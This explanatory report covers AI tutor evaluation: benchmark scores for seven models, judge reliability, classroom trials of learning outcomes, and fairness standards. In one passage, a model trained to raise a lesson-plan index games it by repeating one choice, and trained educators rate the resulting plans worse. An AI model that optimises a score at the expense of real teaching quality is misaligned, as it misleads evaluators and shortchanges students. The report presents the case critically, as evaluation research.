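### Seven models under two prompts

Each model played the tutor under both the plain prompt, a general request to tutor well, and the explicit prompt, which sets out when to support and when to push. The table lists the plain-prompt result first, then the explicit-prompt result.

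| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigor | Avoids over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% → 85.8% | 20.8% → 83.1% | 46.2% → 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% → 83.1% | 8.5% → 79.2% | 43.7% → 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% → 89.6% | 22.3% → 71.2% | 54.6% → 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3% → 88.5% | 15.8% → 64.6% | 59.8% → 81.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 26.9% → 77.3% | 4.6% → 53.1% | 17.3% → 66.5% |
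| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5% → 71.2% | 8.8% → 49.2% | 37.9% → 62.3% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18.1% → 73.8% | 2.3% → 40.4% | 18.8% → 59.8% |
| Human tutors | 45.8% | 18.2% | 49.6% |

With the plain prompt, every model pushed students appropriately in less than a quarter of the moments that called for it. GPT 5.5 did so in 4.6%, but it may have asked for harder thinking more often than that, because a push doesn't count if the tutor also over-scaffolds, and GPT 5.5 often did.

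GPT 5.5 avoided over-scaffolding in about 90 of the 520 moments. At least 70 of those were support moments, because it earned credit for appropriate scaffolding 70 times. So it avoided over-scaffolding in at most about 20 of the 260 push moments, and it pushed in 12 of those. Its main fault was doing too much of the work, whether or not it also asked a demanding question.

With the explicit prompt, GPT 5.5 did far better, earning credit in 138 push moments and missing it in 122. By the same calculation as before, over-scaffolding still accounted for at least 115 of the 122 misses.

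Ai2's own summary of the work, *TutorMoments* (2026), says that the human tutors' poor scores do not show that a well-instructed AI tutor is better than a person. The teachers looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the test is full of the human tutors' mistakes and leaves out most of what they did well. A fair comparison would need moments chosen without regard to how the human tutor handled them.

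The comparison is also uneven in how much each tutor could say. The sessions were spoken, and the average turn was under ten words. The human tutors were scored on a similarly short stretch of conversation, while the AI tutors could write several messages in a single turn. A human tutor building up to a good question might not have reached it yet.

### How well the scorer detects a push

Since an AI judge produced all these scores, Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with the teachers' on transcripts they had set aside. They reported precision, the share of the judge's detections that match the teachers' notes, and recall, the share of cases in the teachers' notes that the judge detects. They tried several models as the judge.

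| What the judge looks for | Precision, Claude Opus 4.8 | Recall, Claude Opus 4.8 | Recall, GPT-5.5 | Recall, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 96% | 90% | 85% | 91% |
| A push for harder thinking | 76% | 55% | 47% | 43% |
| Over-scaffolding noted by at least one teacher | 72% | 68% | 46% | 42% |

The judges were good at recognising scaffolding but much worse at recognising a push. Even Claude Opus 4.8 missed almost half the pushes that teachers had noted. Zhang and colleagues point out that experienced teachers also find rigor hard to define consistently, so inconsistent labelling may explain some of these misses. The researchers developed the judge's instructions mainly with a Claude model, which may be why the other judges did worse.

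A weak judge can only partly explain the low scores under the plain prompt. The judge may have missed some pushes, but the same process scored both prompts, and a jump from 20.8% to 83.1% is far too big to dismiss as random error.

The 83.1% is itself odd, though. If the judge detected 55% of real pushes and never reported one that wasn't there, even a tutor that pushed every time would score only about 55%. So the judge must either detect a larger share of the AI tutors' pushes than of the human tutors', or count some things as pushes that teachers would not.

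The first explanation is quite plausible. With the explicit prompt, the models relied heavily on asking students to justify their answers, doing so 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors. A question like "How did you get that?" is easy to recognise in a transcript. Letting a child work in silence is also a push, but it leaves much less text, and according to Ai2 the human tutors were much more likely to do it. Some of the AI tutors' advantage may therefore come from pushing in a way that a judge can easily see.

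The validation used sessions with human tutors, so it also doesn't show how accurate the judge is on messages written by AI tutors. The judge was given the teachers' view of whether each moment called for support or a push, which might have influenced its findings. It was also a version of Claude Opus, and Claude Opus was among the models being compared. Zhang and colleagues mention that models may rate their own writing higher, although Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first for appropriate scaffolding under both prompts.

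### Is over-helping a fixed trait?

All seven models improved on all three scores when their instructions were rewritten, which suggests that over-helping is not a fixed trait. The models themselves hadn't changed, so they were already capable of this behaviour but didn't produce it when told only to tutor well. Zhao and colleagues' results on linear algebra also count against a fixed trait, since most of the models told to tutor withheld solutions nearly every time they should have.

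This behavior is better described as a default, though explicit instructions don't reliably change it in some models. With identical explicit instructions, appropriate rigor ranged from 40.4% for GPT 5.4 mini to 83.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, the project's website, covers models tested since the original paper and reports the same pattern. Scores were higher with the explicit prompt but still differed widely between models.

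Models can also differ in which instructions they follow. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes an assistant that questions physics students to check whether they understand the laws they are using. Its developers ran the same prompt on two models. GPT 5.4 was strict about making students use their own words, and gave a test user who pasted in answers 1 point out of 6. Claude 5 Sonnet gave the same kind of user 4 points and an extra one, and was freer with praise. But GPT 5.4 also skipped an entire law. The developers chose Claude because they thought more rules could correct leniency but not a skipped question. This was a single round on an early version, so it is weak evidence about which model is better in general.

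*TeachLM* (2025) objects to relying on instructions for a more basic reason. It argues that no finite set of rules can capture good teaching, because learners and their goals vary too much. The researchers had tried to use GPT-4 to build a tutor for student projects, and kept writing more elaborate instructions as new situations came up. The paper also criticises the study modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which it says usually respond to a confused student by rephrasing the problem instead of finding out what caused the confusion.

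The TutorMoments results answer only part of this question. A fairly short prompt changed a great deal, which suggests that instructions can help. But none of the three scores directly measures diagnosis, so a tutor that offers a suitable amount of help could get full marks without ever finding out why the student is stuck.

The alternative is to change the model. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trained a tutor with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. The tutor earned rewards when a simulated student could solve the problem after the conversation, and when it had followed sound teaching principles throughout. The trained model was small, yet it almost matched Google's LearnLM. The researchers could also adjust the balance between supporting the student's learning and getting the student to a correct solution.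 This again suggests that the usual behaviour comes from how developers train and instruct models, not from the technology itself.

Students, however, often get only the default behaviour, because few will write a paragraph about the trade-off between support and challenge before asking about their homework. Zhang and colleagues expect many to type something like "Can you tutor me?", which is even less specific than the plain prompt. They don't know whether popular chat products send such requests to a specialised tutoring set-up. If a product doesn't, the tutoring a student gets will be closer to the left-hand figures in the table than to the right-hand ones.

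Under the explicit prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest and third-highest combined scores for scaffolding and rigor, but both took more than ten seconds on average to complete a reply, which is a long wait for a nine-year-old. Ai2 has since found newer models that are fast and score highly.

### Telling the tutor what will be marked

The explicit prompt is flawed as a test because it tells the tutor exactly what the judge will score. It instructs the tutor to avoid over-scaffolding, described there as "the single most common tutoring failure", and not to miss chances to push for rigor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the prompt "evaluation-aware".

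The explicit results show that a model can follow a description of good tutoring. They don't show that it would recognise good tutoring by itself, or do well on a quality the prompt doesn't mention, such as diagnosing the cause of an error. Similarly, a student who sees the marking scheme before an exam will probably do better, and some of the improvement may be real learning, but the exam no longer shows how the student would have done without the scheme.

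The prompt doesn't specify which moments call for support and which for a push, so following the description should still require the tutor to work that out from the transcript. But a tutor may scaffold and push in the same replay, so one that gives a small hint and asks for an explanation every time could score well without distinguishing between the two kinds of moment.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this by sorting the tutors' moves into categories, such as explaining, hinting and asking for a justification. They then compared the mix of moves in push moments with the mix in support moments, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the share of a particular move in push moments and q is its share in support moments, the divergence is the sum over all moves of

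p × log(p / q)

The divergence is zero when the two mixes are identical, and it grows as they become more different. For example, a tutor might have only two moves, hints and requests for an explanation. If requests make up 60% of its moves in push moments and 40% in support moments, the divergence is about 0.08, using natural logarithms. If the shares are 75% and 25%, it is about 0.55. Swapping p and q can change the result, so the researchers calculated it in both directions.

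| Tutor | Plain prompt | Explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17 and 0.18 | 0.18 and 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 and 0.13 | 0.31 and 0.35 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.12 and 0.13 |
| Human tutors | 0.18 and 0.18 | Not applicable |

Claude Opus 4.8's score for appropriate rigor quadrupled, but the difference between its moves in the two kinds of moment stayed about the same. It seems to have become more demanding in both, rather than better at telling when to be demanding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower for rigor but adapted far more. GPT 5.5 also adapted more than before, though still less than the human tutors. These figures are rough because, as Ai2 later explained, they came from only about 50 moments of each kind, with an adjustment that pulls every value towards zero.

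Training a tutor to meet the criteria optimizes for the score much more strongly than prompting it to meet them. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) found that such training can make the teaching worse. They asked models to plan five learning activities for a student described in a short paragraph. For each activity, the model made five choices, such as how complex the material should be and how much support to give. The researchers scored the plans with an index from −1 to +1 that averaged how well each choice suited the student.

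The researchers tested a leading model on 2,000 cases, picked out the weakest plans, and trained an open model to correct them. The index for these cases rose from +0.05 to +0.42. But when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which were which, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Their ratings of the uncorrected plans did not change.

The trained model had found the best choice for the student and repeated it in all five activities. This earns the highest score on an index that scores each choice separately against a student who never changes. But it is bad teaching, because a student who needs close guidance in the first activity should need less by the fifth. The educators noticed the repetition, which the index could not measure.

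TutorMoments may have a similar problem because it scores each moment in isolation. A tutor that asked "How do you know?" at ten different points in a lesson could earn credit ten times, even though most children would be tired of the question by then. Zhang and colleagues warn that trying to raise isolated scores may distort or narrow teaching. One safeguard is to have teachers read whole lessons without knowing which instructions or training the tutor received, and to ask them about qualities the tutor wasn't told to show.

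## Do students learn more, and which students?

Tests of a tutor's behaviour, such as TutorMoments, assume that students who get the recommended kind of teaching will learn more. Trials with real students can check this, but their results so far conflict. Some found modest gains, others found no gain over ordinary practice, and one found a fall in grades so large that another education researcher doesn't believe it.

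### Better practice, worse exams

In the best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two GPT-4 maths tutors at a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students in three grades took part. GPT Base was a chat window much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solution to each problem, hints designed by teachers, and instructions not to give the answer away. A third group practised without AI. After each practice session, all the students sat an exam on the same material without help.

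| Tutor | Practice marks, compared with no AI | Exam marks, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

GPT Base seemed to help students during practice, but they did worse than students without AI once the researchers took it away. *Generative AI can harm learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. Its students earned more than double the practice marks of students without AI, but scored about the same in the exam.

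GPT Tutor was given the correct solutions, whereas GPT Base had to work them out and could get them wrong. GPT Tutor also withheld answers, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from that and how much from making fewer mistakes. The exam came straight after the practice, so we don't know what students remembered a month later. A thousand students from one school, split into three groups, are too few to show whether a minority did moderately worse than the rest.

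### A large loss at a university

The most worrying result comes from the University of Maryland. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost asked for a study of its AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The provost is a co-author of the paper.

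The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would get the assistant. Fifteen instructors received it, and their students could open it from the course website, but use was optional. A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, describes an assistant based on GPT-4o that drew on materials chosen by the instructor. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards the answer. The University of Maryland's *AI Solutions Update* (2025) announced an upcoming move to GPT-5.

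Trials usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely marks vary. If the standard deviation in a course is 10 points, a fall of 0.37 standard deviations is 3.7 points. When marks follow a bell curve, that would take a student from the middle of the class to a place below about 64% of it. These are the results for sections of the same course:

| Outcome | Effect of having access, in standard deviations |
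|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Views of course pages | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course platform | −0.51 |
| Participation in activities on the platform | −0.90 |

Participation means posting in discussions, handing in assignments and taking quizzes. Some drop in page views is harmless, because a student can ask the assistant when an essay is due instead of looking it up, but a drop in submitted work is harder to excuse. When the researchers added courses that they could match only with a similar course, the loss in grades was 0.29 and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Effects on homework scores ranged from zero to negative.

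Students mostly asked the assistant for information, explanations or solutions, which made up about 74% of their requests. Another 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students (the first in their families to go to university) as for others. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence for other group differences as limited. Researchers who compare many groups will sometimes find a gap by chance, so this one needs to be confirmed in another trial.

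### Can a tool lower grades if few students open it?

*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) argues that many of the main claims in the paper it critiques are unsupported or wrong. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it in a single session. Most of the use was in one or two science or technical courses, and only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode. With so little use, Bartanen would have expected no effect.

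Some arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose the assistant had no effect on students who never opened it. Then the 15% who did would have to account for the whole average loss, and each would have lost about

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

A loss that large would drop a typical student into the bottom 1% of the class, which is not believable for a chatbot that many students opened only once. The share of users may have been higher in the sections of the same course, but even at 30% the loss per user would exceed 1.2 standard deviations. So if the effect is real, most of it must have come from something other than students' own use of the chatbot.

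An instructor with the assistant might set fewer quizzes or answer fewer emails. An official chatbot might signal to students that using AI is fine, and lead them to use ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues, in passages Bartanen quotes, say that readers must take into account the wider use of AI at the university and in society. They also say that their findings apply to the assistant as set up in this trial, not to tutoring with more scaffolding. They thereby concede much of the criticism, though their paper's title still includes the word "tutoring".

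Another possibility is that the two sets of instructors simply differed. Students of one instructor share the same quizzes and the same marking, so their results resemble each other. If each instructor has m students and a share ρ of the variation in grades lies between instructors, N students carry roughly as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The Maryland instructors had about 79 students each. If ρ were 0.1, the 2,379 students would be worth about 270. Researchers can allow for this in their margins of error, but they can't get more instructors out of the same data. When two people teach the same course and only one has the assistant, its effect looks just like a difference in how strictly they mark. Only averaging over many such pairs separates the two, and this trial had 15 at most.

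Participation has the same weakness because it depends on how many activities the instructor puts on the platform. The trial is decent evidence that adding a chatbot to a course website does not by itself improve grades, but weak evidence that talking to an AI tutor lowers them.

### Trials with school students

Liu also led a study of younger students and released it the same month to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad. According to Barshay, 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths practice website, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and the AI tutor gave step-by-step help by text, on a virtual whiteboard or aloud.

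Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equates this to three extra months of learning. But nobody assigned students at random to use Goblins more, and a child who reliably does two extra problems a week may well have improved without it. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial.

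The usage figures are more reliable. Half the students reached two problems a week, whereas the rule of thumb in education technology is that about 5% of students use a product as recommended. But only 6% met the more common standard of half an hour a week.

The two-year Tennessee trial was a randomised test of Khanmigo. *One Click Away* reports that students assigned to it gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in maths over a school year, and up to 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Khan Academy's exercises achieve about the same without AI, so the tutor itself may have added nothing. Nearly all the students tried the tutor, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, so students rarely discussed their mistakes with it.

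The most favourable comparison of AI with human tutors comes from Eedi, a British maths platform. *Research Notes*, from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, describes a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in May and June 2025. In each session, students were randomly assigned to chat with a human tutor, chat with Google's LearnLM or receive hints written in advance. LearnLM was as good as the human tutors at helping students correct their mistakes. On the next, harder topic, students succeeded 66% of the time after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after the written hints.

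Human tutors supervised LearnLM's messages, approving 76.4% of them with little or no editing and changing or rejecting the rest. Because the students worked with a supervised tutor, the SCALE Initiative goes too far in concluding that AI can work as a reliable teaching tool on its own. LearnLM's five-point lead over human tutors is also small for a trial of this size.

The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) describes a newer study in which Eedi's AI tutor again matched human tutors in the help it gave during sessions, but did not improve scores on standardised tests. This suggests that success on the next topic may be a weak predictor of learning over a whole year.

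A study of older students published in December 2026 was less favourable to AI. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one teaching by a person. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that the AI tool struggled to give good feedback. The students were 16 or older and came from a single English college, according to *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报. AI tutoring may have helped them keep trying at hard problems, but human teachers were better at helping them master the problems and easing their stress.

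This doesn't contradict the Eedi trial as directly as the headlines imply. Eedi's human tutors typed to students through a chat window, as LearnLM did. A teacher working one-on-one with a student can do much more than type messages.

### Why do the results differ?

None of these trials gave the same AI tutor to both children and undergraduates, so they don't show that tutors work for one group and not the other. Other studies have found that university students do benefit. *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found a benefit among 334 students who studied an economics text for 25 minutes. That was a short session under controlled conditions, while the Maryland trial covered a whole term of ordinary courses, and this difference in setting leaves little for age to explain.

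There is better evidence that the tutor's design affects learning, since Bastani and colleagues compared two designs within one school. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, also concludes that general-purpose tools without scaffolding can harm critical thinking. Yet the safeguards in GPT Tutor only brought exam results back to where they would have been without AI. Khanmigo's makers designed it to coach students, but it did no better than plain exercises.

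The choice of practice problems may matter more than how the tutor talks. Over five months in high schools, a University of Pennsylvania team paired an AI tutor with a program that chose each student's next problem, and compared this with giving problems in a fixed order. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that the adapted order raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations on a handwritten final exam taken without devices. Students given the adapted order spent longer on the work and made more attempts, but they didn't complete more problems or get harder ones.

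Trials also differ in how they organise the use of a tutor. The Maryland trial offered students a link, which most ignored, while in the Arizona trial teachers assigned the problems. Eedi ran two trials of its wider platform and found a smaller, non-significant effect in the second. Eedi's *AI in education 7* attributes this to how teachers used the platform. In the second trial, only 33% of them used it in the classroom, while most just set homework without following it up. Eedi has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, and teachers' habits were not randomly assigned. But the SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* also concludes that results depend as much on how teachers or parents fit a tool into students' work as on the software.

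Getting students to use an AI tutor isn't enough to make them learn more. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* summarises evaluations in which human oversight increased engagement but not achievement.

The choice of outcome may explain as much of the disagreement as any other factor. Students using Eedi's AI tutor did well on the next topic but not on standardised tests, and students using GPT Base did well in practice but badly in the exam. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students to see whether they would use a tutor to reason through mistakes or to avoid effort. Adak and colleagues cite the experiment's delayed test as evidence that immediate success and lasting learning need not go together.

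A reader's view of AI tutors can therefore depend on which trials they pick. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) describes four randomised trials, all of which found substantial gains. All four tutors had a careful teaching design, and in three of the trials the AI supported people rather than replacing them. Burns wrote in January 2026, before the Khanmigo and Maryland results, and presents the four as exemplary cases. They show what a well-designed tutor can do under good conditions, and a school that buys a tutor may not see similar gains.

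### Few studies measure learning

These trials are a small part of the research. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of tutoring with language models into five levels of evidence.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A single reply or component works | 12 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 |
| Something changes in the task or conversation | 17 |
| Real students learn more | 9 |
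| Students transfer what they learned or retain it after a delay | 1 |

Ten of the 88 studies measured learning in people, and one tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others, such as papers about better simulated students, were not designed to measure human learning, and Adak and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as failure rates. It is fairer to consider only the 34 studies that reported some consequence for the learner or the task, of which ten measured human learning.

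The 88 studies lean towards maths and programming, where tests are easy to mark, and are not a random sample of the field. Adak and colleagues coded doubtful cases as absent, which could make some counts slightly low. They concluded that these tutors can teach, under the right conditions. They didn't calculate an overall effect, because the studies differ too much in their students, length and tests. They also didn't count how many studies compared the effects on different groups of students.

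### What an average can hide

An average effect can be positive while a tutor harms some of the students. Suppose four fifths of them gain 0.15 standard deviations and the remaining fifth lose 0.20. The average effect is

0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08

which is the upper estimate for a year of Khanmigo. Nothing suggests that Khanmigo had this pattern, but the average alone can't exclude it. Averages can also understate a loss. If a fifth of the Maryland students were first-generation and lost exactly twice as much as the others, an average loss of 0.37 would mean about 0.31 for the others and 0.62 for them.

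Most trials are too small to measure reliably how a tutor's effect differs between groups of students. If a trial assigns N students evenly to tutor or no tutor, the standard error of the average effect (the typical error due to chance) is about 2/√N standard deviations. When comparing the effect on a group that makes up a share p of the students with the effect on everyone else, the standard error is larger by a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)). For a group that makes up a fifth of the students, this factor is 1/√(0.2 × 0.8) = 2.5.

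The next table gives the smallest effects that such a trial would detect four times out of five, in standard deviations.

| Students in the trial | Average effect | Difference between a fifth of the students and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 6,000 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Accounting for earlier marks would make a trial more precise than this, and so would testing the same students repeatedly, as Eedi did. Even so, a trial of 165 students could detect only an enormous difference between groups, and the trial by Bastani and colleagues could have detected a large one. Even 6,000 students would often be too few to detect a difference of 0.10, which is more than Khanmigo's average effect. A trial of this kind that finds no significant difference between groups therefore usually hasn't shown that the groups fared alike.

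In the Maryland trial, first-generation students and their classmates had the same instructors, so an instructor who marked everyone down equally would lower the average without creating a gap between the two groups. But strict marking may lower the grades of less-prepared students more. The assistant's owners also still need to explain how it could have hurt first-generation students twice as much if few students opened it.

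Students also differ in how much they use a tutor. In Maryland, Hispanic students were more likely than White students to use the assistant, and students with the weakest high-school grades generally used it more than those with better grades. A tutor's effects, good or bad, would therefore fall more heavily on weaker students. Goblins, which could talk in Spanish and six other languages, seems to have reached English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. However, the Arizona study can't establish how Goblins affected learning, either for these students or for any others.

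Some trials found larger gains for students who started behind. AEI reports that in the University of Pennsylvania trial, beginners gained most, and students at lower-tier schools gained more than those at elite ones. Fischer and colleagues found that their tutor helped most where students knew less to begin with, and also where students were better at managing their own study. A student who knows little and also struggles to plan their work might gain much less than the first finding suggests, though with 334 students the estimate for that combination would be rough.

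The British government plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils, and Tes reports that researchers consider the evidence base for such tutors "lacking". The Cambridge study covered students aged 16 and over at one college, so it can't show how a tutor would affect poorer 13-year-olds elsewhere. A trial to find out would need to recruit enough disadvantaged pupils to estimate the effect on them separately, and test them later without the tutor.

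## What would it mean to teach different groups of students fairly?

An evaluator who calls an AI tutor fair has to say which standard they used, because people can accept the same result and still disagree about what counts as fair. Suppose a trial found that disadvantaged pupils gained exactly as much from the tutor as everyone else. Some people would call the tutor fair, while others would object that these pupils ended the year as far behind as they began it.

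### Five standards of fair teaching

The simplest standard is to treat the same work in the same way, so a tutor should reply in the same way to two students who send the same message, whoever they are. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026) links this view to standardised testing, which treats everyone the same. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) describes two related ideas from computer science. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Counterfactual fairness requires its decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to another group.

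Another standard lets a tutor adapt its replies to each student's needs, as long as it teaches all students equally well. *Algorithmic Bias in Education* (Baker and Hawn, 2022) comes close to this standard when it defines algorithmic bias as a model performing substantially better or worse for some groups than for others. The paper is about systems that predict or score, such as essay markers, but its definition also suits a tutor if we measure the tutor's performance by how well it teaches.

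The remaining standards are about what students learn rather than what the tutor writes. Equal learning gains means that every group improves by the same amount, which Kizilcec and Lee call equality. Equal final outcomes means that every group ends up at the same level, so a group that starts behind has to improve more. Kizilcec and Lee use "equity" to mean progress toward this standard, with the gap between groups shrinking.

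Finally, some people would give priority to the students who are furthest behind. Baker and Hawn argue that working towards equity means starting with the biggest inequities, although their advice is about which problems researchers should tackle rather than which students a tutor should help. The British government's plan to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils is a practical example of this standard.

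The three standards based on learning can favour different tutors. Suppose one group averages 60 out of 100 on a test and another averages 40, and a school can choose between three tutors:

| Tutor | Gain for the group at 60 | Gain for the group at 40 | Final averages | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 70 and 50 | 20 |
| B | 18 | 12 | 78 and 52 | 26 |
| C | 4 | 11 | 64 and 51 | 13 |

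Someone who wants equal gains would choose A. Someone who wants equal outcomes would choose C, which comes closest. Someone who gives priority to the students furthest behind would choose B, because the lower group does best with it. The other group also does best with B, but B widens the gap, which Kizilcec and Lee expect most observers to consider less fair than leaving it unchanged.

Kizilcec and Lee report that most studies of educational technology found results consistent with a widening gap between groups of students. Those studies came before tutors built on today's language models, so they give us reason to check these tutors for the same pattern but don't show that it exists there.

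### Two meanings of equality and equity

People often use "equality" for treating everyone the same and "equity" for treating people differently according to their needs. Suk thinks this confuses whether students receive the same treatment with whether their outcomes are equal. Suk judges equity by outcomes, since equity aims to reduce unjust gaps in them.

By that definition, a tutor can tailor every reply to the student without being equitable. Developers usually design personalised systems to raise the average result, and such a system may help the fastest-improving students most. Suk therefore expects personalisation to narrow some gaps, widen some and leave some unchanged, unless its designers aim to narrow them. Suk also points out that wanting narrower gaps is a value commitment.

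*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) makes a more basic objection. It criticises the assumption, which Kizilcec and Lee state openly, that an innovation is "beneficial in general" and that the remaining task is to share the benefits fairly. The objection has some force for AI tutors. Students using Khanmigo gained about as much as students do from Khan Academy's exercises without AI, so a school that gave every group equal access to Khanmigo might be sharing out very little extra benefit. Kizilcec and Lee partly allow for this, because they count an innovation as less fair if the disadvantaged group gains nothing from it or is left worse off.

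### A student's group and a student's need

A learning need is whatever a particular student has to know or practise, such as the past tense of a verb, to take the next step. Belonging to a group can make a need more likely, but it does not show that the student has it.

Suppose 60 out of 100 English learners need help with the vocabulary in a set of word problems, and so do 10 out of 100 other students. A tutor that helps exactly the students who need it will help 60% of one group and 10% of the other. The rates are unequal, but every student gets what they need. A tutor that helps all the English learners and nobody else will give 40 students help they don't need and leave out 10 who do need it.

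We can write the standard of adapted quality so that it compares only students with the same need. If Q is the quality of the teaching, N is the student's need and G is the student's group, then for every need n and any two groups a and b,

average Q when N = n and G = a  =  average Q when N = n and G = b

Suk uses similar reasoning for test questions. A student's group may affect their ability, for instance through the schools they attended, and ability should affect whether they answer correctly. A question is biased if the group still affects the answer among students of equal ability. By the same reasoning, a tutor may teach students from different groups differently when their real needs differ, but not because of the group itself.

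Comparing averages is not enough to tell these two routes apart. If English learners receive more grammar corrections than other students, they may have made more mistakes, or the tutor may have reacted to the label. An experiment that changes only the label on identical work can separate the two explanations. As Suk notes about tests, someone still has to decide which routes are acceptable, and that is partly a moral judgement.

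A tutor also has to work out what a student needs, and it may do this less accurately for some groups. For example, a student might understand photosynthesis but explain it in awkward English, and the tutor might mistake the awkwardness for confusion. Kizilcec and Lee describe a standard called separation, which requires a system to make correct and incorrect predictions at the same rates for each group. If the tutor re-teaches 25% of the English learners who already understand, but only 5% of the other students who do, it fails this standard.

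Equalising error rates conflicts with treating all students the same, because it usually requires a different threshold for each group, as Kizilcec and Lee explain. In this case, the tutor might ask English learners for one more explanation or a diagram before deciding that they are confused. The same answer would then get a different reply depending on whether an English learner wrote it.

### Why first language and disability are hard cases

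Baker and Hawn propose that evaluators check a category for bias if a designer or teacher can't change whether a student belongs to it. Race and gender qualify, but misusing software to get answers without learning does not, because students choose to do it and better design can discourage it. First language and disability also qualify. Disability is a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act. Baker and Hawn's list of the characteristics that the act protects doesn't include language, but it does include national origin, which is often closely related to a student's first language.

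A tutor can ignore most protected characteristics. A student's race, for example, is not a reason to explain fractions differently. But a student who has spoken English for only a year may need simpler wording, and a student with dyslexia may need the text read aloud. A tutor that ignores these needs and treats every student the same will teach some of them badly.

Hiding the information from the tutor may not work. Kizilcec and Lee warn that a system can infer a missing characteristic from other details, and the student writing that a tutor reads contains many of these. The tutor might then act on a guess about a student's first language without knowing what help the student wants.

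But a tutor that does know can put too much weight on the label. "English learner" covers both a student who arrived last month and one who is nearly fluent. Baker and Hawn criticise researchers for treating large groups such as Spanish speakers as if their members were all alike, and a tutor could make the same mistake. A student's English should also improve even though their first language stays the same, so a tutor that keeps simplifying its vocabulary all year is over-scaffolding.

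Baker and Hawn reviewed the research and found little evidence about bias related to disability or dialect. One of the few studies they found showed that software for scoring spoken English was much less accurate for people who appeared to have a speech impairment but had not asked for special arrangements than for people who had asked or who had no apparent impairment. A tutor with the same weakness would teach worst the students who hadn't disclosed a disability or didn't know they had one. Baker and Hawn found no studies of bias against speakers of particular dialects in educational systems.

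### One paragraph from two students

Ana has been learning English for two years, and Ben has spoken it all his life. Their teacher asks for a short argument about when school should start, and both submit the same paragraph:

> Last year school start at 8 and many student was late. Teenagers need more sleep. So school should start later.

The paragraph has three grammatical mistakes: "start", "student" and "was". The argument is also weak because neither student explains how lateness shows a lack of sleep. The tutor can see from Ana's profile that she is an English learner.

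| Standard | What it requires of the tutor |
|---|---|
| Same treatment | Give Ana and Ben the same comments in the same words |
| Same quality, adapted to need | Help both with the argument and the grammar, and decide how much help to give by seeing what each can correct alone |
| Equal learning gains | Teach so that English learners and other students improve equally in later writing done without the tutor |
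| Equal final outcomes | Teach so that both groups reach the same level, which means more progress for whichever group started lower |
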